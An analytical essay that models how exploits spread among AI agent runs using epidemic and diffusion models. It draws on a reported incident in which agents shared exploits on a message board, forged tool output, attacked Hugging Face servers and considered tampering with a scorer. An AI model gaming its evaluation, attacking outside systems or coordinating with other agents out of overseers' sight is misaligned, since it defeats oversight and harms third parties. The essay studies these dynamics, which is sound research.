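The text in both experiments was designed to spread and included instructions to remember it and pass it on. Exploits on the July board spread mainly because runs wanted what they offered. METR had AI agents analyze the reasoning of 100 runs that joined the Hugging Face attack during the busiest hour for new participants. The agents classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 21 as wanting to help other runs or the group, though METR did not check the classifications in detail. The desire to help probably better explains why runs posted exploits than why others adopted them, since most runs shared their findings freely even when this didn't help with their own tasks.

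This difference affects which agents are susceptible. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that idle agents with no task or identity of their own were more likely to pick up a mind virus. The July board mostly attracted runs with a demanding task they could not complete. Giving agents a task might therefore protect them against contagious ideas, but an impossible task would make them more interested in exploits.

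Copying errors also affect exploits differently from contagious instructions. An assistant that rewords a contagious instruction may drop the part that makes the next reader pass it on, and nothing alerts the assistant to the loss. A run that receives a faulty exploit can test it, see that it fails, and repair it or ask for another copy. The technique for forging tool output improved as it spread because its users kept adding to it.

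For these reasons, the adoption rates of 69% to 100% in *Share-Borne AI Virus* are not estimates of how often a run will use an exploit it reads about. Runs might adopt a working password more often, since it is immediately useful and easy to test, and might adopt a method that could crash the run much less often.

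## Simple contagion: when one exposure is enough

Let p be the probability that a single exposure leads a run to adopt an exploit. It might be close to 100% for a working password and a few percent for a method that could crash the run.

Under simple contagion, a run avoids adoption only if every exposure fails. The probability that it has adopted after k exposures is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 10%, the probability of adoption is 10% after one exposure, 19% after two, 65% after ten and 88% after twenty. Each exposure adds less than the one before, because it makes a difference only if all the earlier ones failed. The *adoption kernel* is the probability of adoption as a function of the number of peers who have adopted or endorsed the exploit. For simple contagion, it is steepest at the start and then flattens. But for a run that still hasn't adopted the exploit, the chance that the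 next exposure works stays at 10%, however many have failed.

The formula assumes that all runs are equally receptive, which they rarely are. Suppose half of them have a p of 50% and the other half can't use the exploit at all. The first exposure converts 25% of the runs, but the second converts only 17% of those that remain, because most of those can't use it.

Logs often record times more reliably than exposures, so restating the formula in hours is useful. If a run encounters the exploit at random moments, c times an hour on average, the probability that it has adopted the exploit after t hours is 1 − exp(−at), where a is c times p. For example, if a run encounters the exploit on a board twice an hour on average, with a 10% chance of adopting it each time, then a is 0.2 per hour and the run has a 63% chance of adopting the exploit within five hours.

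### Spread from run to run

So far the number of exposures has been a given. In an outbreak it depends on how many others have already adopted, and the SIR model, named after its susceptible, infected and removed compartments, adds this feedback:

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

For agents, S is the number of runs that could still adopt the exploit, I is the number of adopters still running, R is the number of adopters that have exited, and N is the total. An adopter would convert β other runs per hour if all of them were susceptible. The actual rate is βS/N, because some of the runs it contacts have already adopted. Adopters exit at a rate of γ per hour, so they last 1/γ hours on average, and the reproduction number is β/γ. For example, an adopter that converts one run every two hours and lasts four hours has a reproduction number of 2.

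With a reproduction number of 2, the number of active adopters grows until only half of the runs are still susceptible, and then it falls. Some runs escape altogether. A formula that follows from Kermack and McKendrick's 1927 model gives the share Z that eventually adopts:

Z = 1 − exp(−R₀Z)

Here R₀ is the reproduction number. The share is 80% if R₀ is 2 and 58% if it is 1.5. The formula for the share is the exposure formula, with R₀Z as the average number of successful exposures each run receives during the outbreak.

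Investigators have to measure the reproduction number early, because its average over a finished outbreak with a single origin is always less than one, however explosive the outbreak was. In an outbreak with 700 adopters and one primary case, the other 699 each got the exploit from another adopter, so the average adopter caused just under one further adoption.

The SIR model also gives every adopter the same chance of exiting in any hour, so many exit almost immediately and a few last much longer. Agent budgets are closer to a fixed allowance. If each adopter in the example lasted exactly four hours, the reproduction number would still be 2, but the number of adopters would initially double every 1.7 hours instead of every 2.8, because none would exit before it had time to pass the exploit on.

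### Discovery and imitation

An SIR outbreak can't begin without an infected individual, whereas copies of one AI model may each find the same exploit unaided. Marketing researchers have a model that allows for both. Frank Bass introduced it in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) and tested it on sales data for eleven products. The central assumption is that the timing of a first purchase depends on how many people have already bought. As Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn explain in *The Bass Model*, the chance that a remaining customer buys now is the sum of a constant and a term that grows with the number of previous buyers:

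dA/dt = (d + qA/M)(M − A)

A is the number who have adopted so far, and M is the number who eventually will. The constant d (usually written p) represents innovation, and q represents imitation. If q is larger than d, adoptions per hour rise to a peak and then fall. If d is larger, the rate is highest at the start and then falls, as with ticket sales for a blockbuster film.

For room temperature control units, Lilien and colleagues use a d of 0.1, a q of 0.41 and a market of 16 million. Those values imply sales of 1.6 million in the first period and a peak of about 2.5 million in the fourth, when imitation accounts for about 60% of the pressure to buy.

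We can treat d as the rate of independent discovery among agents and q as the rate of copying if runs copy mainly from individual adopters, but not if they copy from a message board. The constant term, d, is also called the coefficient of external influence, and a post that everyone can read has a constant influence, like an advertisement. Its readers are copying, but their rate of adoption doesn't depend on how many others have adopted. Anyone who fitted a Bass curve to their adoption times and interpreted d as independent discovery would therefore mistake them for independent discoverers.

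The founder of the July board made a similar mistake. METR found that when other runs began to post, the founder concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, apparently without realizing how much it had inspired them.

### A message board as a contaminated well

Diseases such as cholera can spread through water as well as by direct contact. Tien and Earn (2010), in *Multiple Transmission Pathways and Disease Dynamics in a Waterborne Pathogen Model*, add a water compartment, W, to the SIR model. Without births and deaths, their equations are:

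dS/dt = −(bI + cW)S

dI/dt = (bI + cW)S − γI

dW/dt = αI − ξW

People now catch the disease from one another at a rate set by b and from the water at a rate set by c. Infected people shed pathogens into the water at rate α, and the pathogens die off at rate ξ.

A message board is more like this well than like a chain of handshakes. A handshake requires both people to be present, and each person can shake only so many hands in an hour. A run can post an exploit once and exit, and any number of runs can read the post without taking more of the author's time, so how often this happens depends on the readers. *Share-Borne AI Virus* simulated assistants linked only by documents, and a planted goal still traveled along chains of up to eight hand-offs.

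In Tien and Earn's model, the reproduction number is the sum of what an infected person causes directly and what they cause through the water:

R₀ = bN/γ + cαN/(γξ)

The second part grows without limit as ξ approaches zero and the pathogen survives longer. A run that converts two others an hour through direct messages and exits after three hours causes six adoptions. If it also leaves behind a post that converts two runs an hour for three days, the post adds 144 adoptions, provided enough susceptible runs remain. Messages on the July board did not decay, so the reproduction number of an early post depended largely on how many runs OpenAI later launched. For such outbreaks, it makes sense to count from the post rather than from its author. *Comparing alternative cholera vaccination strategies in Maela refugee camp* similarly defines the reproduction number for cholera by the infections that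 follow the introduction of either infected individuals or pathogens.

A well can also start an outbreak by itself. Tien and Earn consider a sudden influx of pathogens, for example when a water treatment plant fails, and show that the final share becomes

Z = 1 − exp(−R₀Z − D)

where D is the average number of infectious doses that the initial contamination would deliver to each person. Take an exploit with a reproduction number of only 0.5, which would soon die out if it had to pass from run to run. If the first post is prominent enough for D to equal 1, about 75% of the runs adopt it anyway. Even if no adopter ever passes it on, the share is 63%. A reproduction number below one is therefore much less reassuring for a shared channel than for a chain of contacts.

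How much the reservoir matters depends on how long it lasts. *Why the Spectral Radius?*, an introduction to reproduction numbers, explains that a model of direct transmission works well enough when conditions in the environment change quickly. A channel that deletes every message after a minute could be modeled as direct contact. When pathogens persist, the simpler model can fit the data and still be wrong. Tien and Earn simulated a waterborne outbreak with a reproduction number of 9.3 and fitted an ordinary SIR model to the daily cases. The two curves were almost identical, but the fitted model had a reproduction number of 4.5. In a second example, the fitted reproduction number was nearly right, but the infectious period was 22.5 days instead of 12.6. An investigator who overestimated the infectious period of agents in this way might look for long-lived runs that kept spreading an exploit,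 when the runs had exited and only their posts remained.

Tien and Earn suggest measuring pathogen levels in the water to separate the two routes. For agents this is fairly easy, because a copy of the board preserves the reservoir's contents, often with a time for each message. But unlike people who drink from the same well and get much the same water, a run chooses which messages to open and can find a warning next to the exploit.

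### Adapting the models to agents

A model of agent runs needs a changing population as well as a reservoir. Let S be the number of susceptible runs, A the number of adopters still running and W the number of usable posts:

dS/dt = L − hS − xS

dA/dt = hS − xA

dW/dt = αA − ξW

h = d + bA + cW

Susceptible runs adopt the exploit at rate h, which combines independent discovery (d), direct contact with adopters (b) and reading the board (c). L is the number of runs that become susceptible each hour, and x is the rate they exit. Unlike birth and death rates in a human population, L and x can change abruptly.

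L depends on when researchers launch batches, but a newly launched run isn't necessarily susceptible. The runs that looked for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. If OpenAI had spread a batch of 1,000 runs evenly over ExploitGym's tasks, about 220 would have received a task that no model had ever solved, and most of the others would have had less reason to look for ways to cheat. Even a run with an impossible task needs time to give up on it. The founder of the July board took at least seven hours, so a batch launched at noon may supply few susceptible runs until the evening.

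Exits remove susceptible runs and adopters but leave W unchanged. Runs launched together with equal, fixed budgets tend to exit at about the same time, so x stays low for hours and then jumps. An outside shutdown like the one on July 12 has the same effect, even on batches with different start times. If the posts survive, the next batch can start with them already in place.

The term cW needs the most care. It implies that a hundred posts are a hundred times as infectious as one, which makes sense for bacteria in water but not for a hundred messages describing the same password. When one good post tells readers all they need, it is better to replace h with a constant, a, from the moment that post appears. If nobody joins the pool or exits before adopting, this simplified model gives

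A(t) = M(1 − exp(−at))

where M is the initial number of susceptible runs. This is also the Bass curve with q set to zero. Setting d to zero instead, and starting with one adopter, produces the S-shaped logistic curve, in which each new adopter speeds up the spread.

### The first six hours of the July board

METR counted the agents that had posted on the main board, not including files. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted, and after six hours, 76 had. Adoption here means a first post, so the figures measure participation in the board, not the use of any particular exploit.

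The board gained 53 participants in the first three hours and 23 in the next three. On a reservoir curve, each three-hour gain is the same fraction of the previous one, in this case 23/53, or 0.434. Setting exp(−3a) equal to 0.434 gives a fitted rate a of about 0.28 per hour. Later gains shrink by the same ratio (about 10, then 4, then 2), so the total approaches a ceiling of about 94.

A logistic curve that starts with the founder alone also passes through both counts. Its ceiling is about 76 and its growth rate is about 1.7 per hour, so the number of participants doubles roughly every 24 minutes at first.

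| Hours after the first message | METR's count | Reservoir curve | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | — | 23 | 5 |
| 2 | — | 40 | 22 |
| 3 | 53 | 53 | 53 |
| 6 | 76 | 76 | 76 |
| 12 | — | 90 | 76 |

Both models fit exactly because each has two adjustable parameters and there are only two observations, so the fit is not evidence for either model. The full Bass model has a third parameter, so many of its curves would pass through the same two points. Lilien and colleagues call for at least four observations to fit it.

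The fitted growth rate also depends on the assumed number of initial participants. If some users of the earlier, rival board moved over, the main board effectively started with more than one. A logistic curve that starts with five has almost the same ceiling, 77, but its growth rate drops from 1.7 to about 1.2 per hour.

Counting participants during the first two hours would be the best way to choose between the curves, because their predictions differ most then. At one hour the reservoir curve is more than four times as high as the logistic one. A count at twelve hours would be harder to interpret, since new runs had begun to arrive by then. METR reconstructed when each run in its transcripts first encountered the board and when it first wrote there, so the early counts should be recoverable. Launch records would show how many runs were available to join, which would let investigators calculate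 whether the remaining runs were joining at a constant rate, as in the reservoir model, or at a rate that rose with the number of participants.

The message counts are weak evidence about the effect of repeated exposure. Agents posted 1,188 messages in the first three hours and 765 in the next three. If every message were an independent exposure with the same chance of success, runs that had not yet joined should have been much more likely to join in the second period, when over a thousand messages were already on display. Yet fewer runs joined. Either most of the susceptible runs had already joined, or additional messages had little effect once a run could see that the board existed.

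METR published individual adoption times for a different practice, signing messages cryptographically. The first agent posted its public key at 07:33 on July 13. Six agents had posted keys by 08:01, nine by 08:39 and 19 by 09:51. A logistic curve that starts with one agent, levels off at 19 and matches the count at 08:01 gives 17 by 08:39. The corresponding reservoir curve gives 11, which is much closer to the actual count. Nineteen agents are too few to settle much, and the early burst may have come from the first signer's announcement that future go-ahead messages would need a signature. The example still shows that a list of times is much more informative than two totals.

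Roughly 1,200 runs eventually took part in the board, more than twelve times as many as either ceiling (76 or 94) would have predicted on the morning of July 9. Both curves assume a fixed pool of runs, but METR's data show that many more joined as OpenAI launched further sets on July 10 and 11. A better curve for the first six hours would not have helped, because predicting the total required knowing the launch schedule. The rate of 0.28 per hour might still apply to later batches, in which case half of the susceptible runs in a new batch would post within about two and a half hours. That prediction can be checked, though later runs found a far larger and busier board.

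### Why one post can be enough

The main argument for treating exploits as simple contagions is that a run can test them. People often wait for several friends to endorse a new product or political cause because they can't quickly check for themselves whether it is any good. A run that reads about a password can try it, and after that the number of agents that recommended it matters little.

An agent doesn't need much trust in the author to test a posted method. Suppose it estimates that the method has only a one in ten chance of working, but would save five hours if it did. The expected saving is half an hour, so a one-minute test is worthwhile even if nobody else has vouched for the method.

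Runs on the July board tested methods quickly. One reader checked a method for forging tool output by running a harmless command whose output it could predict. It got back the forged text instead, and the command finished immediately although it should have paused.

A single message may also have had more effect because the agents were copies of the same model or of similar ones. The founder's first post was a string of abbreviations that named the task and the bug and asked for ideas. METR notes that agents often seemed to understand such messages immediately, even though an outsider would have needed more context, and suggests that similar models working on similar tasks already shared that context. In a population of different models, a reader might need several messages to work out what the first one meant.

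The attack on Hugging Face only partly fits this account. Participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90%, but hundreds of runs joined only after a second run reproduced the method for making a Hugging Face server disclose its files. An agent that then left another project to organize the attack noted in its reasoning that the method had been confirmed. The confirmation may have made the exploit easier to use, or it may have been the second endorsement that many runs were waiting for, and the rise in participation is compatible with either explanation.

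### What a test cannot settle

An agent can test whether an exploit works more easily than whether using it is wise. Agents warned newcomers not to look at their flags, for fear of a scorer they imagined, even though the method for computing flags was easy to test and should have been widely adopted on that basis. They couldn't test whether the scorer existed without submitting an answer, which ended the run. An investigator who counted only submitted flags would have missed how many agents knew the method, because knowledge of it spread much more easily than its use.

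Testing can also be risky. If trying a method carries a 20% chance of crashing a run with ten hours left, the trial loses two hours on average, four times what the method in the earlier example was worth, so it makes sense to let others go first. A run called 49903 reasoned similarly. It had proposed that runs set up scripts to report how the scorer worked after they submitted their answers, and several agents near the end of their budgets tried the idea. When 49903 neared its own submission, it was considering a more ambitious version that would also tamper with the scoring. It estimated that the risk to its own task was perhaps more than 20% and that the tampering would help in less than 5% of cases, and it deleted its script minutes before submitting. The idea then largely died out until a coordinator assigned other agents to recruit volunteers for it.

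Readers can also test a method only if they have something to run, which may be why the earliest methods for forging tool output had few imitators. In the simple model, this just means a low p, which a clearer post would raise.

A run can't test some innovations alone. A message board is useless until somebody answers, unlike a stolen password, which works even if only one run has it. The rival board started about five hours before the main board, yet the main board soon became far more popular. Simple contagion can explain this if the rival board was harder to find, since fewer runs would have been exposed to it. But runs may also have preferred the board where they could see others already posting, in which case joining depended on a threshold of visible participants.

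## Complex contagion: when agents need to see several others

An agent that joins a board only after enough others have posted there has a threshold, like the people in Granovetter's square. Those people could all see each other, but agents may see only some of their peers, so a threshold model for agents also has to specify which peers each agent sees.

### Thresholds on a network

Duncan Watts, a network scientist, published such a model in 2002. Each agent adopts once the fraction of its contacts that have adopted reaches its threshold. According to *Local cascades induced global contagion*, Watts divided agents into innovators, who adopt unprompted; vulnerable agents, who need one contact to have adopted; and stable agents, who need more than one. An agent with k contacts is vulnerable if its threshold is above zero but no more than 1/k. With a threshold of 20%, an agent with five contacts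 is vulnerable and an agent with six is stable.

In a large random network, a single early adopter can start a large cascade only if vulnerable agents keep reaching other vulnerable agents. Let P(k) be the share of agents with k contacts, ρ(k) the share of those that are vulnerable, and z the average number of contacts. A randomly chosen link leads to an agent with k contacts with probability kP(k)/z, because well-connected agents have more links. If that agent is vulnerable, it adopts and exposes its other k − 1 contacts. The cascade grows if each adoption causes more than one further adoption on average:

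Σ k(k − 1)ρ(k)P(k) > z

This is Watts's cascade condition. *Contagion on complex networks with persuasion* writes it as an equality, which marks the tipping point. If every agent has four contacts, the inequality reduces to 3ρ > 1, so more than a third of the agents must be vulnerable.

More contacts can therefore prevent a cascade. *Threshold Cascade Dynamics in Coevolving Networks* describes a range of connectivity in which large cascades occur. Below that range the network is in disconnected pieces, and above it one adopter is too small a fraction of anyone's contacts to make them adopt.

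The upper limit exists because non-adopters count against adoption. Centola and Macy contrast this with thresholds set as a number of adopters, where non-adopters have no effect. The second kind of threshold probably describes a message board better, because a reader sees who has posted but not who read the posts and declined.

### One long tie, worked by hand

A network connection can have opposite effects depending on whether an agent must see one adopter or two before it adopts. In an example ring of agents numbered 1 to 16, each agent sees the two nearest agents on each side. Agents 1 and 2 have already adopted the exploit.

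If one adopter is enough, agents 3, 4, 15 and 16 adopt in the first round, and the behavior reaches everyone in four rounds. A long tie between agents 1 and 9, on opposite sides of the ring, cuts this to three rounds, because agent 9 adopts in the first round and starts a second outbreak.

If an agent needs to see two adopters, only agents 3 and 16 adopt in the first round, because each can see both 1 and 2. The behavior then spreads by one agent per round on each side and reaches the whole ring in seven rounds. The long tie no longer helps much. Agent 9 sees agent 1 but doesn't see a second adopter until agent 7 adopts in round five. Agent 9 then adopts in round six instead of round seven, but the whole ring still takes seven rounds.

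The long tie slows the spread if it replaces a local one. Without the tie between 4 and 5, agent 5 can see only one adopter, agent 3, so the spread stalls there and has to reach agent 5 from the other direction.

| Network | Rounds if one adopter is enough | Rounds if two are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ring alone | 4 | 7 |
| Add a tie between 1 and 9 | 3 | 7 |
| Remove the tie between 4 and 5, add one between 1 and 9 | 3 | 10 |
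| Add ties 1–9, 2–9 and 2–10 | 2 | 4 |

In the last row, agent 9 sees two adopters, and agent 10 then sees agents 2 and 9. Agents 9 and 10 can then convert their neighbors. Centola and Macy call such a set of ties a wide bridge. If each agent must see *a* adopters before it adopts, a wide bridge on a ring like this needs *a*(*a* + 1)/2 ties, which is three ties for two adopters and six for three. In a large network, random ties rarely land close enough together to form a wide bridge.

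### Between simple and complex

Real behavior may fall between these two rules. Dodds and Watts (2004), in *Universal behavior in a generalized model of contagion*, treat both as special cases of one model. At each time step, every member of a population meets another at random and, if the other is infected, receives a dose with probability p. Each member remembers the doses from the last T time steps and becomes infected when the total dose reaches its own threshold. The model reduces to simple contagion if any single dose is enough, and becomes a threshold model if infection takes several doses.

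The outcome depends mainly on P₁, the probability that one dose infects someone, and P₂, the probability that two doses do. Suppose T is 10 and P₂ is 40%.

- If P₁ is at least 20%, which is half of P₂, the contagion behaves like a disease. Once it is infectious enough, even a tiny outbreak grows.
- If P₁ is between 10% (1/T) and 20%, there is a range of infectiousness in which an outbreak needs a critical mass to survive. At higher levels, any outbreak can grow.
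- If P₁ is below 10%, an outbreak always needs a critical mass.

Contagion with independent exposures always belongs to the first class, because a second exposure can at most double the chance of adoption. In the middle class, a tiny difference in the share initially infected can decide the outcome. In one example, an outbreak that began with 17.4% of the population infected died out, while one that began with 17.5% reached 90%.

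If members remembered 100 time steps instead of 10, the lower boundary would fall from 10% to 1%, and fewer contagions would always need a critical mass. An agent's own memory may be short, but a board that keeps every post lets the agent reread old ones. The model doesn't distinguish between two doses from one member and one dose from each of two members, so it can't be used to tell whether several notes by one author reinforce each other.

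### Why an agent might wait for others

Centola and Macy give four reasons people may need several sources before they adopt something. The first, strategic complementarity, is that an action can be worth more when others take part, as in a strike. This applied to the July runs' joint effort to deceive the scorer, since a run working alone would have had less to gain.

The second reason is credibility, since a surprising story is easier to believe from several people. Agents need such confirmation less when they can test a method. The third is legitimacy, because people are more willing to join a protest or wear strange clothes once others have made it seem acceptable. The fourth is emotional contagion, the excitement that builds in a crowd. It is the hardest of the four to apply to language models.

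Doubt about legitimacy is the best reason to treat the use of exploits as a complex contagion. An exploit can take effort or carry risk, and it can clearly break the rules. A run can test whether a stolen password works, but not whether it is allowed to use the password, so it may decide that from what other runs do.

This could create a threshold. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 20% chance that an action is allowed, and that each peer is twice as likely to take the action if it is allowed. The odds start at 1 to 4 and double with every peer the agent sees taking part. The probability rises to 33% after one peer, 50% after two, 67% after three and 89% after five. If the agent acts only when it thinks the action is more likely than not to be allowed, it will join after seeing three peers. If it starts at 5%, it will need to see five.

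The calculation assumes that the peers judged the matter independently. Copies of one model that have read the same posts may all make the same mistake, and then a hundred of them provide little more evidence than one. An agent that counts each copy as independent evidence will be far too confident.

A single message can also be enough to overcome an agent's doubts about legitimacy, as it was for the run that took another's "GO" as authorization to attack Hugging Face's systems. One source with apparent authority can have as much influence as many ordinary peers, so the same action could spread as a simple contagion from a coordinator and as a complex one among equals.

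### A measured adoption kernel

Researchers can measure a language model's adoption kernel directly by varying the number of adopters in its prompt. Banerjee and Moghaddas did this in October 2026, mainly with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. In their standard prompt, they told the model that it was Morgan, a reasonable person who tends to accept a claim when enough trusted peers do, unless the claim is clearly false. They then gave it a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston and told it how many of its ten peers had accepted the forecast and that the rest had not weighed in. The model had to answer ADOPT or DECLINE.

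They did not have to collect many answers and count them. A language model gives each possible next piece of text a score, and they converted the difference between the scores for the two answers into a probability:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(score for ADOPT − score for DECLINE)))

Repeating this for zero to ten peers produced an S-shaped kernel. The first few endorsements had little effect, the next few had a large one, and then the curve flattened. Less plausible temperatures shifted the curve to the right.

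The threshold was the number of peers at which the probability of adoption reached 50%. For a plausible forecast, it was 3 if the peers were professional meteorologists and 9.4 if they were people known for spreading rumors. The agent's own description mattered just as much. Agents described as credulous adopted after one endorsement, while skeptical ones never did, even when all ten peers agreed. With the same model, a few sentences in the prompt could therefore make contagion simple, complex or impossible.

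Banerjee and Moghaddas next placed 30 agents in a network where each had about six neighbors, and started with 12% of them as believers. They compared a clustered ring, in which an agent's neighbors were often neighbors of each other, with a random network, and ran each 100 times. They repeated the comparison with a second small model, Mistral-7B, and with claims about commuting times.

| Model and claim | Final share of believers, clustered network | Final share of believers, random network |
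|---|---|---|
| Qwen, temperature | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Mistral, temperature | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Qwen, commuting time | 0.62 | 0.48 |

The belief spread further on the clustered network each time, as Centola and Macy's theory predicts. The researchers had chosen claims near the tipping point, because a very plausible claim would spread on both networks and an absurd one on neither.

They also tested for *hysteresis*, in which the state of a system depends on how it got there. They measured a second kernel, the probability that an agent keeps a belief it already holds, and raised the share of permanent believers from zero to 40% before lowering it to zero again. The population adopted an implausible forecast only when the share was considerable, but once everyone had adopted it, everyone kept it even after the share returned to zero. The least plausible forecast, 45°C, was the hardest to establish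 and no easier to remove. The gap between the upward and downward paths, measured as an area, was 0.252 for that forecast and 0.067 for one of 22°C.

### From weather forecasts to exploits

The results are consistent, but they are partly due to the standard prompt, which instructed the model to accept a claim once "enough" peers had. That is close to an instruction to have a threshold. The experiment shows that small models follow such an instruction smoothly and also weigh plausibility and source. It is weaker evidence that an agent without the instruction would behave the same way.

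The two models have three and seven billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models, and could not reason before giving their one-word answers, whereas the agents in the July runs often reasoned at length. The prompt also represented peers only as a number. On a real board, an agent reads what its peers wrote, and one post containing working code could influence it more than ten endorsements.

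Agents can test a password immediately, but they could not check a weather forecast until the next day, and they faced no penalty for believing a wrong one. The measured kernel is therefore a poor guide to how agents adopt a working credential. It is somewhat better for modeling how they decide whether they are allowed to use the credential, because they can't test that either.

The network simulations add two assumptions. An undecided agent gets another chance to adopt at every step, so small probabilities accumulate. An agent with a 5% chance per step has a 54% chance of adopting within the simulation's 15 steps. The simulations also convert the fraction of believing neighbors into a count out of ten, so an agent with three believers among six neighbors receives the same prompt as one with five among ten.

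Hysteresis may matter less in a population with high turnover. The 30 agents stayed for the whole simulation, whereas runs exit and are replaced by new ones that have no belief to retain. But if old posts make it look as though hundreds of others have adopted, the consensus could persist after all the runs that formed it have exited.

### Other networks of language models

In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) tested whether agents respond to the number of their contacts who support a post or to the fraction. They told another small Mistral model that it was a social media user trying to maximize engagement, that it followed k peers, and that m of them supported a political post. They then asked it to answer YES or NO to sharing the post. They repeated the question 200 times for each combination of k and m, with k as high as 155.

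Neither rule fit, because as an agent's contacts increased, the number of sharers it needed rose and the fraction fell. When 2 of its 10 contacts had shared, an agent shared with a probability of at most 1%. When 20 of 100 had, the probability was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. For a 50% chance of sharing, an agent needed about 6 sharers among 20 contacts, 9 to 15 among 50, and 12 to 18 among 152. These results also weaken the upper limit in Watts's model, because well-connected agents needed a smaller fraction than others.

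A post's content could make a complex contagion nearly simple. When one of its three contacts had shared a post, an agent shared it 82% of the time if it supported gun rights, and at most 23% of the time if it was any of the other three posts. By Dodds and Watts's test, the gun-rights post is in the disease-like class for these agents, since 82% is more than half of P₂, which cannot exceed 100%. It was also the only post whose audience suddenly became large in a sparse network of 1,000 agents, jumping from about 1.6% of agents to 73%.

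Baumann and Starnini could predict the results of most of their full simulations from the measured probabilities alone, but not when they averaged over agents with different numbers of contacts. The study used one model and one prompt, and the agents had no memory.

Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) studied conventions instead, in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*. Their agents met in pairs, and each chose between two words, trying to match its partner. The researchers simulated up to 100,000 agents by using recorded response probabilities from four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. They then added a committed minority of agents that always chose the less popular word, and measured how many it took to overturn an established convention.

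On the network with the most unequal connections, the median was 3% if the committed agents had the most contacts, 16% if the researchers placed them at random, and 35% if they had the fewest. The median also varied by model. When everyone could meet everyone, it was 0.2% for Llama to switch to its preferred word and 43.5% for QwQ-32B to abandon its own. Agents succeed in this game by matching a partner, so strategic complementarity is built in. The results probably apply better to shared practices, such as how to format messages, than to an exploit that works for a single user.

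Passaro and colleagues also found a case in which Llama agents could not agree on "young" or "old" when everyone mixed freely, but always agreed when each kept the same four neighbors. The effect disappeared when the researchers reshuffled the neighbors before every meeting. This fits the idea that small groups reinforce one another locally, although these networks lacked the overlapping neighborhoods of a clustered ring.

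All three studies found that populations of language models have tipping points, and that where these fall depends heavily on the model and the content. In the two later studies, denser networks usually made spread easier or consensus faster. None of the studies involved asking an agent to do anything risky or forbidden.

### When clustering helps

The advantage of clustered networks is the most disputed part of the theory, because critics object that very few people have a strict threshold. In *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, Eckles and colleagues assume that two adopting neighbors are always enough to convert someone, but that a single one has a small chance of doing so. In the ring above, agent 9 might adopt after seeing only agent 1. If an agent next to it also adopted by chance, the pair could convert others in both directions.

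In their simulations with 1,000 members, a chance of 0.74% was enough for random ties to speed up the spread. With a chance of 5%, moving a tenth of the ties at random shortened the average time to spread in all five collections of real social networks they tested, including networks from 175 Chinese villages.

*Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* (Wan, Riedl and Lazer, 2024) explains why both sides can be right. Random ties reach more people, while clustered ties give each person more reinforcement. In the paper's model, the chance of adoption per exposure is p₁ until a person has seen a set number of adopters, and p₂ afterward. Even in the most favorable setting, clustering increased the final share of adopters by five percentage points or more in only 22% of the tested combinations where p₂ was at least as large as p₁. Clustering helped mainly when p₁ was near zero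 and p₂ near one, and never when p₂ was less than about 1.9 times p₁. Studies of people rarely find a ratio of p₂ to p₁ above two.

Clustering helps even less if adopters remain influential for longer. On a random network where everyone has k contacts, a behavior can spread widely without any reinforcement once p₁ exceeds

1 − (1 − 1/(k − 1))^(1/T)

where T is now the number of time steps for which an adopter can influence others. With six contacts, this is 20% if T is 1 and 2.2% if T is 10. A post that stays on a board for days has a very large T, so even a tiny chance of adopting after one exposure could be enough.

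Banerjee and Moghaddas can reply that their agents fall within the narrow region, because the agents almost never adopted without reinforcement and almost always did with enough of it. That is true of the agents they tested, but their prompt helped put the agents in that region. The gun-rights post is clearly outside it, because the adoption rate after the first exposure was 82%, and even a rate of 100% after the second would be only 1.2 times as high.

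Much of the dispute is also irrelevant on a board that everyone can read, because all the runs see the same adopters and there are no separate neighborhoods to cluster. Thresholds can still matter there. *Network localization governs social contagion dynamics with macro-level reinforcement* (2025) models a contagion in which each person responds both to individual contacts and to how widespread adoption is overall. As the contagion becomes more infectious, the final number of adopters rises smoothly if the overall influence is weak, but jumps if that influence is above a certain strength.

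## Telling simple from complex contagion in agent records

A sudden jump in adoption can come from a threshold, from simple contagion, or from hundreds of runs that never read each other's messages. To tell these apart, investigators need to know what each run had read before it adopted the exploit.

### Why an S-shaped curve proves neither

Adoption often starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, so the running total forms an S. Suppose a lab launches 1,000 runs with impossible tasks at the same moment, and each run gives up after about seven hours and independently finds the same exploit. If the discovery times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one hour, the total still forms an S. A logistic curve, the usual result of simple contagion from run to run, looks almost the same if its growth rate is 1.7 per hour and its midpoint is at hour seven.

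| Hours after launch | Independent discovery | Simple contagion | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| 6 | 16% | 15% | 16% |
| 7 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | 84% | 85% | 84% |
| 9 | 98% | 97% | 98% |

The last column comes from a threshold model in which 2% of the runs adopt at hour five without prompting and the others check once an hour how many have adopted. If 14% of the runs wait for 2% adoption, 34% wait for 16%, another 34% wait for 50% and 14% wait for 84%, total adoption matches independent discovery at every hour. Freely chosen thresholds can match any rising curve, so a good fit is not evidence of reinforcement.

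An S-shaped adoption kernel is much better evidence because its horizontal axis is the number of peers instead of time. But to measure a kernel from records, investigators have to be sure that the peers caused the adoption.

### Similar runs and shared surroundings

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, ask why Ian might jump off a bridge after his friend Joey did. Joey's example may have inspired him, the two may have met through a thrill-seeking club, or the bridge may have been falling apart under them both. Restraining Joey would help keep Ian from jumping only if Joey influenced him.

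The club explanation is especially hard to rule out. Joey's behavior is a clue to his personality and, because the two are friends, to Ian's personality too, which affects what Ian does next. Joey's past behavior therefore predicts Ian's future behavior even if Joey has no influence on him. Shalizi and Thomas prove that, without strong assumptions, observation cannot separate influence from similarity when the trait behind the friendship is hidden.

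On the July board, reading another run's posts corresponds to friendship, and being stuck on an impossible task corresponds to a love of thrills. A stuck run was more likely to explore the package server and find the board, and also more likely to cheat. For this reason, Anderson considers the strength of the spread between agents unclear. Runs that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, and their peers' behavior may have helped them justify cheating.

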